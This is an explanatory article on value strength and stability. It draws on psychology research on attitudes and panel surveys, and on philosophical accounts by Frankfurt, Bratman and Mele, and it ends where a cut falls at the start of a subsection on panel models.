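# Value Strength and Stability: How Firmly Held Values Resist Change

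## What does it mean to hold a value firmly?

Value strength is the degree to which a value lasts, resists change, and affects what its holder thinks and does. It differs from how highly the holder ranks the value. Two people can both rank honesty first, yet one may abandon it under pressure that the other hardly notices. Social psychologists have studied this firmness since the 1980s, though mostly in people's attitudes to single issues such as abortion or capital punishment. Survey researchers have tracked values themselves over time, philosophers have asked what it means to be unable to give up a value, and some recent studies give value questionnaires to language models. The attitude studies are the most detailed, so psychologists extrapolate much of what they believe about firm values from firm attitudes.

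### Values, attitudes and preferences

A value is a broad, lasting goal or standard, such as honesty or security, by which a person judges options across many situations. In an influential 1973 account, the psychologist Milton Rokeach defined values as enduring beliefs that some way of behaving, or some state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, notes that Rokeach assumed every value ranks above or below every other, while Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is now among the most widely used, allows two values to matter equally to a person. If Schwartz is right, a questionnaire that forces a strict ranking will put one value above another even when the person holds them equally. The person's values will then seem to have changed if the two swap places a year later, even though they haven't.

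An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of one particular thing. Most people have a clear attitude towards a mosquito in the bedroom at night, for example, but nobody holds it as a value (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021, *Attitudes and Values*). Attitudes can be negative, whereas values are nearly always things people favour, and values matter more to how people see themselves.

To have a preference is to like or choose one option over another, such as the train over the plane. One preference can rest on several values, such as thrift, care for the climate and safety, and it can reverse when ticket prices change even though none of those values has changed. A person's value system consists of their values, the order of priority among them, and the ways they support or conflict with one another.

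### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz developed the best-known map of those relations. In the overview *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the individual organism, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. The ten values form a circle, and the table lists them in order around it, so the last value is next to the first.

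| Region of the circle | Values and their goals |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature); benevolence (the welfare of the people one deals with often) |
| Conservation | Conformity (not upsetting others or violating norms) and tradition (respect for inherited customs), which share a wedge; security (safety and stability) |
| Self-enhancement | Power (status, control over people and resources); achievement (success by social standards) |
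| On the border | Hedonism (pleasure) |
| Openness to change | Stimulation (novelty and challenge); self-direction (independent thought and action) |

Neighbouring values are compatible because the same action tends to serve both. Someone who works for personal success usually gains authority too, so achievement sits next to power. Values on opposite sides conflict, since seeking personal success often gets in the way of helping people who need one's time. People can still pursue both, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings (Schwartz, 2022, *Understanding values*).

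Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the ten values into nineteen narrower ones in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, but kept the circle. Hanel and colleagues describe experiments in which raising or lowering one value moved its neighbours in the same direction and its opposites in the other, but left the values at right angles to it unchanged. An attack on one value therefore usually affects others too.

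The circle describes which values pull together and which pull apart. It leaves open how firmly any particular person holds any of them.

### Importance, certainty, strength and inertia

In ordinary talk, calling a value "strong" conflates several properties. Importance is the priority an agent gives a value relative to its other values. Certainty is how sure the agent is that the value is correct. Inertia is how little the value moves under a given amount of influence, and susceptibility is how much it moves. A devout teenager may rank tradition first, regularly doubt it, and abandon it in their first term at university. Tradition then has high importance for the teenager, but low certainty and low inertia.

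Strength is the broadest of these terms. The psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty gave the standard definition in 1995, writing about attitudes. They defined strength as "the extent to which attitudes manifest the qualities of durability and impactfulness" (quoted in Miller and Peterson, 2004, *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*). A durable attitude lasts over time and resists attack, and an impactful one affects how a person processes information and what the person does. The definition also works for values, since nothing in it is specific to attitudes, but whether the findings about attitudes also apply to values is a separate question.

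Krosnick and Petty defined strength by its consequences. If a strong value is by definition one that lasts and guides action, then "she kept her value because it was strong" only repeats that she kept it. An explanation needs some other property that an observer can measure beforehand. Researchers have proposed many, including importance, certainty, knowledge about the matter, accessibility (how quickly the attitude comes to mind), and ambivalence (how mixed the person's feelings are). Separate studies have linked each of these to durability or impact.

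Psychologists then argued about whether these many properties are really the same thing. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, review the dispute and show why the usual statistics could not settle it. One study measured several properties of people's attitudes to capital punishment and abortion. An exploratory factor analysis, which looks for clusters among correlations, grouped importance with knowledge. But in a direct test on the same data, a model in which a single underlying factor produces both fit badly. On an index of misfit where 0.06 or less is acceptable, it scored 0.37 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion, while a model with two separate factors scored 0.03 and 0.06.

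Eaton and colleagues suggest asking whether the properties have different causes and effects, and the evidence on this is clearer. Voters who were certain of a policy attitude were less willing to accept any candidate but their own, while the importance they attached to the attitude made no difference. Certainty and importance were both associated with intending to vote, but only importance predicted who actually voted. Eaton and colleagues conclude that strength is an umbrella term for several outcomes with several sources, and the voting results strongly support this for attitudes. A single "strength score" for a value would need a justification that nobody has yet provided for attitudes.

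### A month in a dishonest office

Suppose Nora and Paul start work in the same week at a firm whose sales staff routinely lie to customers about delivery dates. On their first day, both fill in a questionnaire and rank honesty first. A month later, Nora still ranks it first, but Paul ranks it fourth and tells the lies without discomfort. Luttrell and Togans (2021) describe a similar pair for attitudes. They add that the difference matters in practice because an attitude can predict later behaviour only to the extent that it does not change in the meantime. An employer could not have used the first-day rankings to predict which recruit would stay honest.

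The ranking can't show who holds honesty more firmly, since Nora and Paul gave the same answer. Ratings are slightly more informative. If Nora gives honesty 9 out of 10 and her next value 5, while Paul gives 9 and 8.8, a small shift could reorder Paul's list but not Nora's. But that gap still measures importance, and how well importance predicts stability depends on the value.

Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and estimated the correlation between the two occasions at different levels of importance. For power over resources it was 0.25 at the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 at the 80th. Most values showed some such rise. The two benevolence values did not: each stood at 0.50 at both points. Macmillan's *Ten Cross-cultural Values,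 Ranked by Importance*, a textbook table, lists honesty under benevolence. So for honesty, of all values, a high rating on day one may be poor evidence of firmness. (Lake and colleagues did not test honesty by itself, so this is a guess from the family it belongs to.)

Asking Nora and Paul how certain they are might distinguish them, and so might timing their answers. Miller and Peterson distinguish measures that rest on people's own assessment of an attitude from measures of how the attitude operates, such as how long someone takes to start answering after a question ends. For accessibility, ambivalence and knowledge, the two kinds of measure are almost uncorrelated, so an employer could not substitute one for the other. People wrote letters and gave money over a political issue when they called it important to them personally, but not when they merely thought it important for the country.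 "Is honesty important?" is therefore probably the wrong question to ask Paul, because he could say yes without honesty being important to him personally.

The closest the firm could come to testing inertia is to have both recruits read an essay against honesty and then rate the value again. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) did this with equality in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, and participants who had first worked out a defence of the value changed their ratings less than those who had not. The method has two drawbacks. Maio and Olson (1998) found in *Values as truisms* that analysing one's reasons for a value can change it, so a probing interview may alter the value it is meant to measure. The essay also exposes the recruits to only ten minutes of influence, far less than Paul had from being around his colleagues every day for a month.

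A second questionnaire at the end of the month does tell Nora and Paul apart, but it shows a difference in inertia only because they went through the same month. If Nora had spent the month in a back room with a scrupulous bookkeeper, her unchanged score would show that her value was stable, but not how much pressure it could take. Paul might have kept honesty first for forty years in a different job, even though his value had less inertia than Nora's.

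### Has the value changed at all?

Paul may be hiding his value, so his new answers do not prove that it changed. Schwartz points out that circumstances make some values hard to express, such as universalism for people with strongly ethnocentric friends. An anonymous questionnaire, or a conversation away from the office, would help show whether Paul still holds his value and is hiding it.

Another possibility concerns activation. A value is activated when it comes to mind and affects a decision, which can happen without any change in how important the value is to the person. Schwartz holds that a value influences action when it is both important to the person and relevant in the context. In an office full of sales targets, Paul may think about achievement all day and rarely about honesty. If so, he should give his old answer when asked about honesty on a Sunday afternoon, away from work.

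Paul may also have changed his mind about the facts. If he now believes that every customer in the trade treats a promised date as a rough guess, then he thinks he is deceiving nobody and so isn't being dishonest. We can test this by correcting the belief, for example by showing him a customer who planned a wedding around the date, and seeing whether he goes back to telling the truth.

Paul could also change what he takes honesty to cover, which would be harder to notice. Hanel and colleagues report that people asked to picture equality thought of different things, such as treating one's children alike, paying women and men the same, or abolishing racism. Similarly, Paul could go on ranking honesty first while coming to apply it only to his friends and not to his customers. A questionnaire that records only the rank would not detect this change.

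Researchers draw these lines in different places. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, define value change as a change in a value's importance that appears as a new rating or ranking on a questionnaire, whether temporary or lasting. This definition is easy to apply, but it includes a rating that moves for an hour after an experimenter's prompt, even if the prompt only activated the value. A report that "values changed" may therefore describe only a temporary shift.

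### Stability of what?

"Values are stable" can mean three different things. Mean-level stability is how little the average importance of a value changes in a group. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their positions relative to one another on a value, usually given as a correlation. Ipsative stability is how well one person's own ordering of values holds over time. *Stick to your role!*, a study of language models, illustrates the last two with a pair of questions: does Jack always value tradition more than Jane does, and does Jack always value tradition more than benevolence?

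The invented ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 10, show how each can change while another stays the same. Ana, Ben and Carla rate honesty and security in one year, and the lower rows give three possible sets of ratings for the next year.

| | Honesty (Ana, Ben, Carla) | Security (Ana, Ben, Carla) | Average for honesty | Order of people on honesty | Each person's top value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
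| First year | 9, 8, 7 | 4, 4, 4 | 8 | Ana, Ben, Carla | Honesty |
| Everyone slips | 7, 6, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 6 | Ana, Ben, Carla | Honesty |
| Ana and Carla trade places | 7, 8, 9 | 4, 4, 4 | 8 | Carla, Ben, Ana | Honesty |
| Security overtakes | 9, 8, 7 | 10, 10, 10 | 8 | Ana, Ben, Carla | Security |

When everyone's honesty rating falls, the average drops by two points and the rank-order correlation is 1. When Ana and Carla trade places, the average stays the same and the correlation is −1. When security overtakes honesty, the honesty ratings don't change, but honesty is no longer the top value for any of the three people. To avoid missing this kind of change, researchers often subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's scores. Ana's honesty score then drops from 2.5 to −0.5, which better reflects the change in her priorities.

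We can learn little about individuals from a change in a group's average. In *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller (2026) pooled thirteen years of answers from 31,981 Americans and found that average ratings of conformity, power, achievement and benevolence rise and fall twice a year. Different people answered each week, so the data cannot show that any one person's values follow the seasons.

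Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, calculated all three kinds for the same 1,599 Dutch people over twelve years. The correlation between a person's own ordering of values in 2008 and in 2020 averaged 0.61, rank-order stability averaged 0.44, and mean-level change appeared mostly among Millennials. Most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' lists would correlate to some degree. Part of the 0.61 comes from that shared pattern, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that people are steadier within themselves than relative to others. The 0.44 also depends on how reliably the questionnaire measured each value. Bardi and Goodwin warn that reliability affects correlations over time, and that the widely used Schwartz Value Survey measures universalism more reliably than tradition.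 Tradition can therefore look less stable even if people hold both equally firmly.

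## What, according to philosophers, keeps a value in place?

Surveys can show that a person ranked benevolence first in both 2008 and 2020, but not why the ranking lasted. Three American philosophers have offered quite different explanations. Harry Frankfurt traced firmness to the will, arguing that there are things people cannot bring themselves to do and don't wish they could. Michael Bratman treats valuing as a kind of plan, and argues that it is rational for people not to keep reconsidering their plans. Alfred Mele asks what it would take for a particular person to get rid of a value in particular circumstances, and whether that person could do it.

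One case can test all three. Miriam is devoted to her six-year-old son, Leo. A doctor offers her a free and painless pill that would end the devotion by morning. Leo would go to live with an aunt who loves him, and Miriam would sleep well, work more and never miss him. Presumably she refuses, as most devoted parents would. What explains the refusal, and what could change it? (Devotion to one child is narrower than a value such as benevolence. But Frankfurt counts ideals and traditions among the things people love, and Mele uses a devoted father as an example of someone who cannot give up his values.)

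Some philosophers build stability into the definition of valuing. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, counts an attitude as valuing only if it is stable over time and the person stably takes it to represent who they are. On that definition, a recruit who drops honesty after a month in a dishonest office may never have valued it. Mele's definition, as Zhang explains in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand*, requires only that a person want something and judge it good. Mele's definition suits the question of what keeps a value in place better, because it allows a person to hold a value loosely.

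### Frankfurt: what a person cannot bring themselves to do

Frankfurt (2005) begins *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* with the difference between wanting and caring. Someone may want to flick a crumb off the table and not mind if the wish disappears. A person who cares about something also wants to go on wanting it. They see neglecting the desire as a lapse, and they tend to revive it when it fades. If Miriam cares about Leo and notices after a hard month at work that she has hardly thought about him, this bothers her, and she takes Friday off to be with him. Caring therefore includes maintaining the desire, which alone would make a value last longer than a whim.

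Frankfurt describes love as a form of caring that people cannot start or stop at will. It brings what he calls volitional necessity, which means there are things people cannot bring themselves to do, even though they have the power and skill to do them. Nothing physical prevents Miriam from swallowing the pill, but Frankfurt would call the act "unthinkable" for her. He also holds that some choices are so far out of the question that having to deliberate about them is a sign that something is wrong.

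Addiction can be just as hard to resist as love. But according to Frankfurt, the addicts he has in mind submit unwillingly to a force they regard as alien, whereas a wholehearted lover fully endorses the love and has no wish to be free of it. The lover acts voluntarily despite having no real alternative, a combination that *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love* (Frankfurt, 2009) treats as a category of its own.

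In *Some Mysteries of Love*, Frankfurt (2000) also considers a case similar to the pill. He imagines people who have a way to undermine their love but are so satisfied with it that they could not bring themselves to use it. He argues that they could not take seriously the question of whether it is a good idea to love as they do. On this view, the doctor's offer would not change Miriam's values.

Arguments about Leo's merits would not move her either. Frankfurt denies that parents love their children because they have noticed their value. He suspects he would go on loving his own children even if they turned out to be ferociously wicked. If the love does not rest on a judgment of the child's worth, refuting such a judgment will not weaken it. Values in general can't work this way, however, since participants in Bernard, Maio and Olson's experiment held equality more firmly after working out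 a defence of it. Perhaps few of them loved equality in Frankfurt's sense.

Volitional necessity need not be permanent. Frankfurt says that love comes and goes within a single life, and that people can sometimes arrange circumstances in which it is likely to fade. They may also discover that two things they love conflict, or that what they love is different from what they thought. Miriam's devotion could therefore fade over ten years, even if she could never have ended it in one evening.

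The account's weakness is the word "wholehearted". Frankfurt admits that real people are usually ambivalent, but he stipulates that lovers are not, to keep the discussion manageable. If Miriam took the pill, he would conclude that something had already undermined her love or that it had never been wholehearted, so no behaviour could count against the theory. Krosnick and Petty's definition of strength risks being circular in the same way.

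An observer could avoid the circularity by measuring Miriam's mixed feelings a week before the offer. The theory would then predict that parents with no reservations will refuse, which seems likely. But it would predict much less about the many parents who sometimes have reservations and would still refuse.

### Bratman: valuing as a policy

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, proposes that to value something is, in the basic case, to have a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration when deciding what to do. Miriam can have such a policy and still feel conflicted. People judge far more things good than they value in this sense. Miriam may think opera is splendid and never let it affect a decision, but she gives Leo's needs heavy weight whenever she considers a job, a flat or a holiday.

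If valuing is a policy, the reasons it is rational to stick to policies should help explain why values last. Bratman argues that people have too little time and attention to reconsider everything they have settled each time new information arrives. They also need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. Miriam chose her flat because it is near Leo's school, and Leo's father arranged his shifts around the days she collects Leo. If she reconsidered every evening how much Leo matters, she would have little time for anything else, and his father could not rely on her to collect Leo on Thursday.

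Bratman applies this reasoning at two levels. He first asks which habits of reconsidering, and of not reconsidering, would best serve a person's ends over time. He then counts a particular refusal to reconsider as reasonable if it comes from a good habit, even when reconsidering on that occasion would have turned out better. He expects the best habits to include leaving matters settled by default, with exceptions. A parent with such habits would say "no, thank you" to the doctor and go home.

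But suppose Miriam is offered the pill after a week of broken nights. She thinks it over, and for the moment she would rather take it. Bratman concedes that it is unclear how to extend the case for not reconsidering to someone who has already reconsidered. His own example is a drinker who has a policy of one glass of wine at dinner and wants to work afterwards. When the waiter offers a second glass, the drinker would rather have it, just this once. Bratman gives two arguments that it can still be rational to refuse.

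One argument appeals to regret. The drinker knows that they would regret the second glass tomorrow and would be glad to have refused it. People who plan normally identify with their later point of view, so this knowledge can give them reason to discount the passing preference. The argument works well for wine but badly for the pill. Miriam will probably be glad if she refuses the pill, but she will feel no regret if she takes it, because it removes the concern that would have made her regret it. Anticipated regret therefore offers little protection against changes that erase a value completely.

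The other argument concerns which of a person's attitudes represent them. Bratman holds that attitudes do so largely by organising thought and action over time, since this continuity helps to make someone the same person from year to year. The drinker's policy organises many evenings, while the wish for a second glass organises only the next few minutes. Miriam's devotion has shaped six years of work, housing and friendship, so it has a much better claim to represent her than one night's exhaustion does. This seems to me the better defence of her refusal. It would be weaker if she had spent a year carefully planning a life without the devotion, because that plan would organise her future too.

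Bratman later added a reason for stability that does not depend on saving time. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) takes up Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight for the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, then changes his mind and leaves, although neither option ever seemed better to him. Each choice expresses something he values, so he governs himself at each moment. But he governs himself less well over time, because his choices don't connect as the steps of a plan do. When a person follows through on a decision, Bratman suggests, their earlier and later selves are like partners acting together.

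The same account explains how much can change while a value stays in place. Plans have levels, so a student can switch from criminal to tort law and still be following the plan to take a law degree. Bratman says that if the student has conclusive reason to switch, refusing would be mere stubbornness. Similarly, Miriam might abandon her rules about bedtime and sweets out of devotion to Leo, because the rules were bad for him. An observer who saw only the rules change might mistakenly think that her devotion had weakened.

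### Is the stability of plans anything special?

A critic can object to Bratman that most intentions last as a side effect of scheduling, and that nothing further requires justification. Any reasoner whose thinking takes time must deal with questions in some order. While Miriam is doing her tax return, her policy about Leo stays the same because she has not got round to reconsidering it. A computer program that worked through a list of tasks would show the same stability without needing a norm in favour of old plans.

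The objection seems right about much of ordinary life. It also fits Maio and Olson's finding that people's ratings of a value can shift after they analyse their reasons for it, which is what we would expect if some values last mainly because nobody examines them. But scheduling protects a policy only until it comes up for reconsideration. The doctor has asked Miriam directly, and the critic still has to explain why a parent who has thought about the question for an hour says no.

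Another objection is that a past decision cannot create a reason. If it could, people could make a foolish act sensible just by deciding on it beforehand. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit but finds at the table that yesterday's resolution does nothing to stop him and that he must decide again. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, names Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny among those who doubt that rationality requires loyalty to plans as such. Kolodny says such loyalty might amount to "psychic tidiness".

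Bratman replies that a prior policy adds no new reason and only places the burden of proof on whoever wants to change it. If having decided were itself a reason, it could outweigh a slightly better alternative. A burden of proof matters when the agent can't tell which option is better, as with Sartre's young man. Bratman accepts that a clear present preference for something else defeats the old policy except in special circumstances, such as expected regret, and he calls the contrary view "policy worship".

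The reply answers the objection, but it leaves plans with only modest resistance to change, while Miriam's devotion seems to do far more than break ties. Bratman's definition of valuing suggests where the additional resistance comes from. If her policy is to give Leo's interests great weight, she will also apply it when she considers the pill, so she will count the loss to Leo heavily and the offer will look bad. Her value therefore influences her decision about whether to keep it. Someone who wanted to change it would have a better chance when she was too tired to apply it, or if they could persuade her that Leo would benefit.

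### Mele: whether this agent could give it up

Mele looks at the agent's abilities. *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) describes his view that an agent is "practically unable to shed" a value during some period if their psychology prevents them from bringing about the conditions that would enable them to shed it, and those conditions are not going to arise in some other way. Whether a value is unsheddable therefore depends on the agent and the time, so one person may be able to shed a value that another cannot.

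In Miriam's case the enabling condition is swallowing the pill. If she can't bring herself to do that, and nobody will give it to her secretly, her devotion is unsheddable. Her neighbour Tess is just as devoted to a daughter and would give the same answers on any questionnaire. But Tess has come to think that the devotion is ruining her life, and she could swallow the pill, so her devotion is sheddable as long as the doctor's offer stands. If the doctor withdrew the offer and Tess had no other method, her devotion would become unsheddable, even though her feelings had not changed.

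Whether a value stays in place also depends on what the person believes. Weimer recounts Mele's example of a deeply devoted father whom CIA agents convince that they will make sure his children flourish if he gets rid of his parental values, and destroy his children's lives if he doesn't. His devotion now gives him a decisive reason to shed it. If Miriam were in his position, the same concern for Leo that made her refuse the pill might lead her to swallow it, even though she loves him no less than before.

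The bargain also creates a conflict between two of Frankfurt's claims. He says that lovers can't help treating a benefit to the beloved as a powerful reason to act, and that nothing in wholehearted lovers would give them an interest in ending their love. Under the CIA's threat, Miriam's love gives her just such an interest, so the two claims can't both hold without some qualification. Frankfurt could answer that what she finds unthinkable is abandoning Leo. Taking the pill would abandon him in the original case but rescue him in this one. That seems a more believable description of a devoted parent, but it means that her will is fixed on Leo's good, and on her own devotion only as long as it serves him.

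People can hate a desire and still be unable to shed it. Weimer retells Mele's story of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately becomes addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later judges that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the desire, but she can't. Weimer adds a second example, an addict with exceptional willpower and access to treatment. She could quit if she ever judged it best, but her desire lasts because the addiction keeps her from thinking about the question clearly, or at all, and she never reaches that judgment. A test based only on whether people can carry out a decision to change would classify her desire as easy to shed.

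Values can last because nobody presents the evidence that would change them. Martin Luther supposedly told the Diet of Worms in 1521, "Here I stand; I can do no other", and Frankfurt uses him as an example of volitional necessity. Weimer imagines giving Luther reliable evidence, the night before, that his views rested on biblical passages inserted by a rebellious translator. Luther might be unable to take the evidence in, or he might weigh it and change his mind. If nobody produced the evidence, he would look equally immovable at the Diet in either case. The historical Luther reportedly said that he would retract if Scripture or clear reason convinced him, so his firmness seems to have had a limit.

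### Ann, Beth and the brainwashers

In Mele's best-known case, two people hold the same values equally firmly but came to hold them in different ways. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her priorities grew out of her own life and reflection. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has concluded, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as Ann does and loves it. When she reflects on her life, she approves of it, as Ann does of hers.

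The two now hold their values equally firmly, since by stipulation any argument, bribe or holiday that would leave Ann unmoved would leave Beth unmoved too. Every measure of strength from the previous section, from ratings of certainty to response times, would give the same result for both. Yet most people feel that industriousness is Ann's own value in a way that it isn't Beth's. If they are right, how firmly someone holds a value and whether it is truly theirs are separate matters.

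As Weimer reports Mele's view, a value is compelled if the agent acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacity to control their own mental life and, as a result, they are practically unable to shed it. There are exceptions, for example if the agent arranged the bypassing. Beth was brainwashed, so her new values are compelled if she is practically unable to shed them, but not if she could drop them whenever she judged it best. Ann may be just as unable to shed her values, but they are not compelled, because she did not acquire them through bypassing.

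Frankfurt denies that history matters in this way. He argues that people become responsible for their characters by identifying with their attitudes now, whether or not they caused those attitudes. The present effort is what counts, "not the story of how we came to be" in our situation. Nobody designs their life from scratch, he points out, and causes outside a person's control can produce a will in complete harmony with itself. On this view, if Beth is as wholehearted as Ann, her values are as much her own. Cyr calls Frankfurt's account of free will "structuralist" because it depends only on the agent's psychology at the time of action, and notes that the standard objection to it uses cases of manipulated agents.

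Others who set history aside look for a hidden difference between the two women. Weimer discusses David Shoemaker's suggestion that victims of mind control cannot critically examine their implanted values. Weimer answers that the brainwashers don't need to remove that ability. They can make the new values so central that Beth uses them to judge everything else and rarely questions them. Miriam's policy stays in place the same way when she considers the pill, and many people's deepest values probably do too, so this can't be what makes Beth's values foreign to her.

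Frankfurt's strongest point is that everyone starts with values they did not choose, so anyone who thinks a value's history matters has to explain how an upbringing differs from brainwashing. Mele's condition answers at least part of this. A small child has little capacity for self-control to bypass, whereas Beth had plenty and had used it to reach the opposite conclusion. I find that persuasive, although it does not settle the case of a sixteen-year-old in a strict sect. (Legitimate influences are discussed in "When should a value resist change?") The dispute matters less for measuring firmness than it may seem, since both sides agree that Ann and Beth are equally hard to move.

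### The resilience of an object's value

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction about the value of things, rather than how firmly people hold their values. In *Normative Resilience*, Andersson and Werkmäster (2022) separate how valuable an object is from how resilient its value is, meaning how much evaluative change it can withstand without becoming better or worse. In one of their examples, Alexander beats Gustaf in two races, easily in the first and narrowly in the second. He is equally the winner both times, but less would have had to change for him to lose the second. Similarly, they say two people can have equal dignity even though one is closer to losing the rational capacities on which, in this example, dignity depends.

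Andersson and Werkmäster explain the difference between a value's degree and its resilience using the theory that a thing is valuable if there is reason to favour it. The degree depends on how intensely there is reason to favour it, and the resilience depends on how strong the reasons are for favouring it that intensely. Two paintings might deserve the same moderate admiration, the first on overwhelming grounds and the second on grounds that barely outweigh the objections. They are equally good, but a small new flaw could lower the value of only the second. Resilience can also differ by direction, so that an object's value is hard to reduce but easy to increase.

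A value's importance and its strength can differ in much the same way, as they did for Nora and Paul. A value can likewise resist change more in one direction than the other, which researchers could easily miss. Someone may readily come to care more about honesty but hardly ever come to care less, so an experiment that only tries to make people care more would make the value look weakly held.

The parallel is limited because a person's hold on a value depends on causes as well as reasons. For Andersson and Werkmäster, only a change in the reasons can alter an object's value. They discuss an employee who ought to take out the rubbish because the boss ordered it, after a coin toss decided which of two colleagues would have to. They count the obligation as resilient because the reason behind it is strong, even though the coin could easily have landed the other way. By contrast, if Miriam's refusal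 depended on whether the doctor made the offer before or after she had slept, her hold would be fragile, however strong her reasons were. And if someone slipped the pill into her tea, she would stop caring about Leo although her reasons for caring about him were as good as ever.

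## How stable are people's values over the years?

Over a few years, most people's values stay roughly where they were relative to other people's. Researchers know this from panel surveys, in which they ask the same people the same questions at least twice and correlate the answers. The correlations are well short of perfect, though. Lasting change could explain this, but so could passing moods or careless answers, and two rounds of a survey aren't enough to tell these apart.

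### What repeated surveys have found

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster et al., 2019) reviewed 19 publications covering 25 samples in which researchers had measured adults' Schwartz values at least twice. It found moderate to high rank-order stability, even among people going through potentially life-changing transitions. Changes in values were small and rarely matched what theory or comparisons between age groups would predict. For example, older people tend to care more about tradition and security than younger people do, but this may be because they grew up in a different time rather than because ageing changed them.

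In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) spent three years following one of the largest panels, a national sample of 3,962 people in New Zealand aged 25 to 75. Participants' value priorities were highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined.

Teenagers' values have been less stable. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2026) reports correlations over three years ranging from 0.30 for valuing one's freedom of action to 0.56 for valuing obedience to rules. The adolescents' own rankings of their values correlated at 0.66 over time, but at 0.45 after the researchers removed the pattern that the whole group shared.

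People's values seem to have settled somewhat by their twenties. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) surveyed 270 Italians aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart. The average correlation between people's scores on the same value was 0.69 from the first survey to the second and 0.77 from the second to the third.

Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, compared four groups: 811 school pupils in Germany and neighbouring countries, two groups of about 120 British students each, and 135 Australian adults. The table shows their results alongside those of the other studies, including the Dutch study by Leijen and colleagues.

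| People | Interval | Rank-order correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British students | 3 months or 1 year | 0.48 to 0.76, depending on the value | Bardi, Lee and colleagues |
| School pupils, average age 15 | 9 months | 0.58 to 0.68 | Bardi, Lee and colleagues |
| Australian adults | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58 | Bardi, Lee and colleagues |
| Adolescents | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 | *Stability and change in mid-to-late adolescence* |
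| Young Italian adults | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 (averages) | Vecchione and colleagues |
| Dutch adults | 12 years | 0.44 (average) | Leijen and colleagues |

The correlations don't fall consistently as the interval grows. The Italians' values look more stable over four years than the Australians' do over two. This may be due more to the questionnaires than to the people. The Australians picked the most and least important values from a series of short lists, while the Italians rated how much they resembled people in short descriptions.

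Bardi, Lee and colleagues mainly studied how one person's values change together. They found that the changes followed Schwartz's circle, as they do in experiments, but the circle's two dimensions accounted for only about a third of the variation in how people changed. The rest followed some other pattern or none. A temporary mood could also make changes follow the circle. A pupil who feels ambitious on the day of the second survey may rate power and achievement higher and benevolence lower, then return to normal within days. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule this out with only two surveys.

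### How measurement error makes values look less stable

Even if security mattered exactly as much to each person in a town as it had two years earlier, the correlation between surveys taken at those two times would be below 1, because some people misread a question or answer in a hurry. These errors differ between surveys, so they add variation to each set of scores that the two sets don't share.

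Psychologists use the term reliability for the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If the errors in the two surveys are unrelated to each other and to people's real positions, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in the first survey × reliability in the second)

To correct for measurement error, researchers divide the observed correlation between two measurements by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If reliability is 0.80 both times, a perfectly stable value will show a correlation of only 0.80, and an observed correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.75 after correction. In *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019), a study of personality traits over 50 years, such a correction raised the average correlation from 0.23 to 0.31.

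The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of reliability. The usual estimate, Cronbach's alpha, depends on how closely a person's answers to different questions about the same value agree. Among the school pupils, the correlations over nine months for all ten values lay between 0.58 and 0.68. Alpha for achievement was 0.79, so if it was the same in both surveys, the corrected correlation is between 0.73 and 0.86, which looks reasonable. Alpha for tradition was only 0.47, so on the same assumption the corrected correlation is at least 0.58 ÷ 0.47, or 1.23, which is impossible because a correlation cannot be higher than 1.

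The correction fails here because tradition is a broad value, with questions about both religious belief and modesty. Someone who is devout but not modest will answer the two kinds of question differently, and alpha counts that difference as error even though the person may well give the same answers next year.

A repeat survey after a short interval gives a better estimate of reliability. Bardi, Lee and colleagues cite a review by Schwartz in which values correlated at about 0.90 over a month and about 0.60 over two years, among people with no particular changes in their lives. If 0.90 is the reliability, the two-year correlation corrected for error is 0.67, and ordinary error would explain only about a sixth of the gap between 0.60 and a perfect correlation. But this method counts anything that lasts a month as real, including the effects of a miserable winter, so the rest of the gap may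 still contain a lot of temporary change.

### Lasting change or fluctuation around a baseline?

Surveying the same people three times makes it possible to separate lasting change from temporary change. The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used such surveys in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* to compare two models of how people arrive at their answers.

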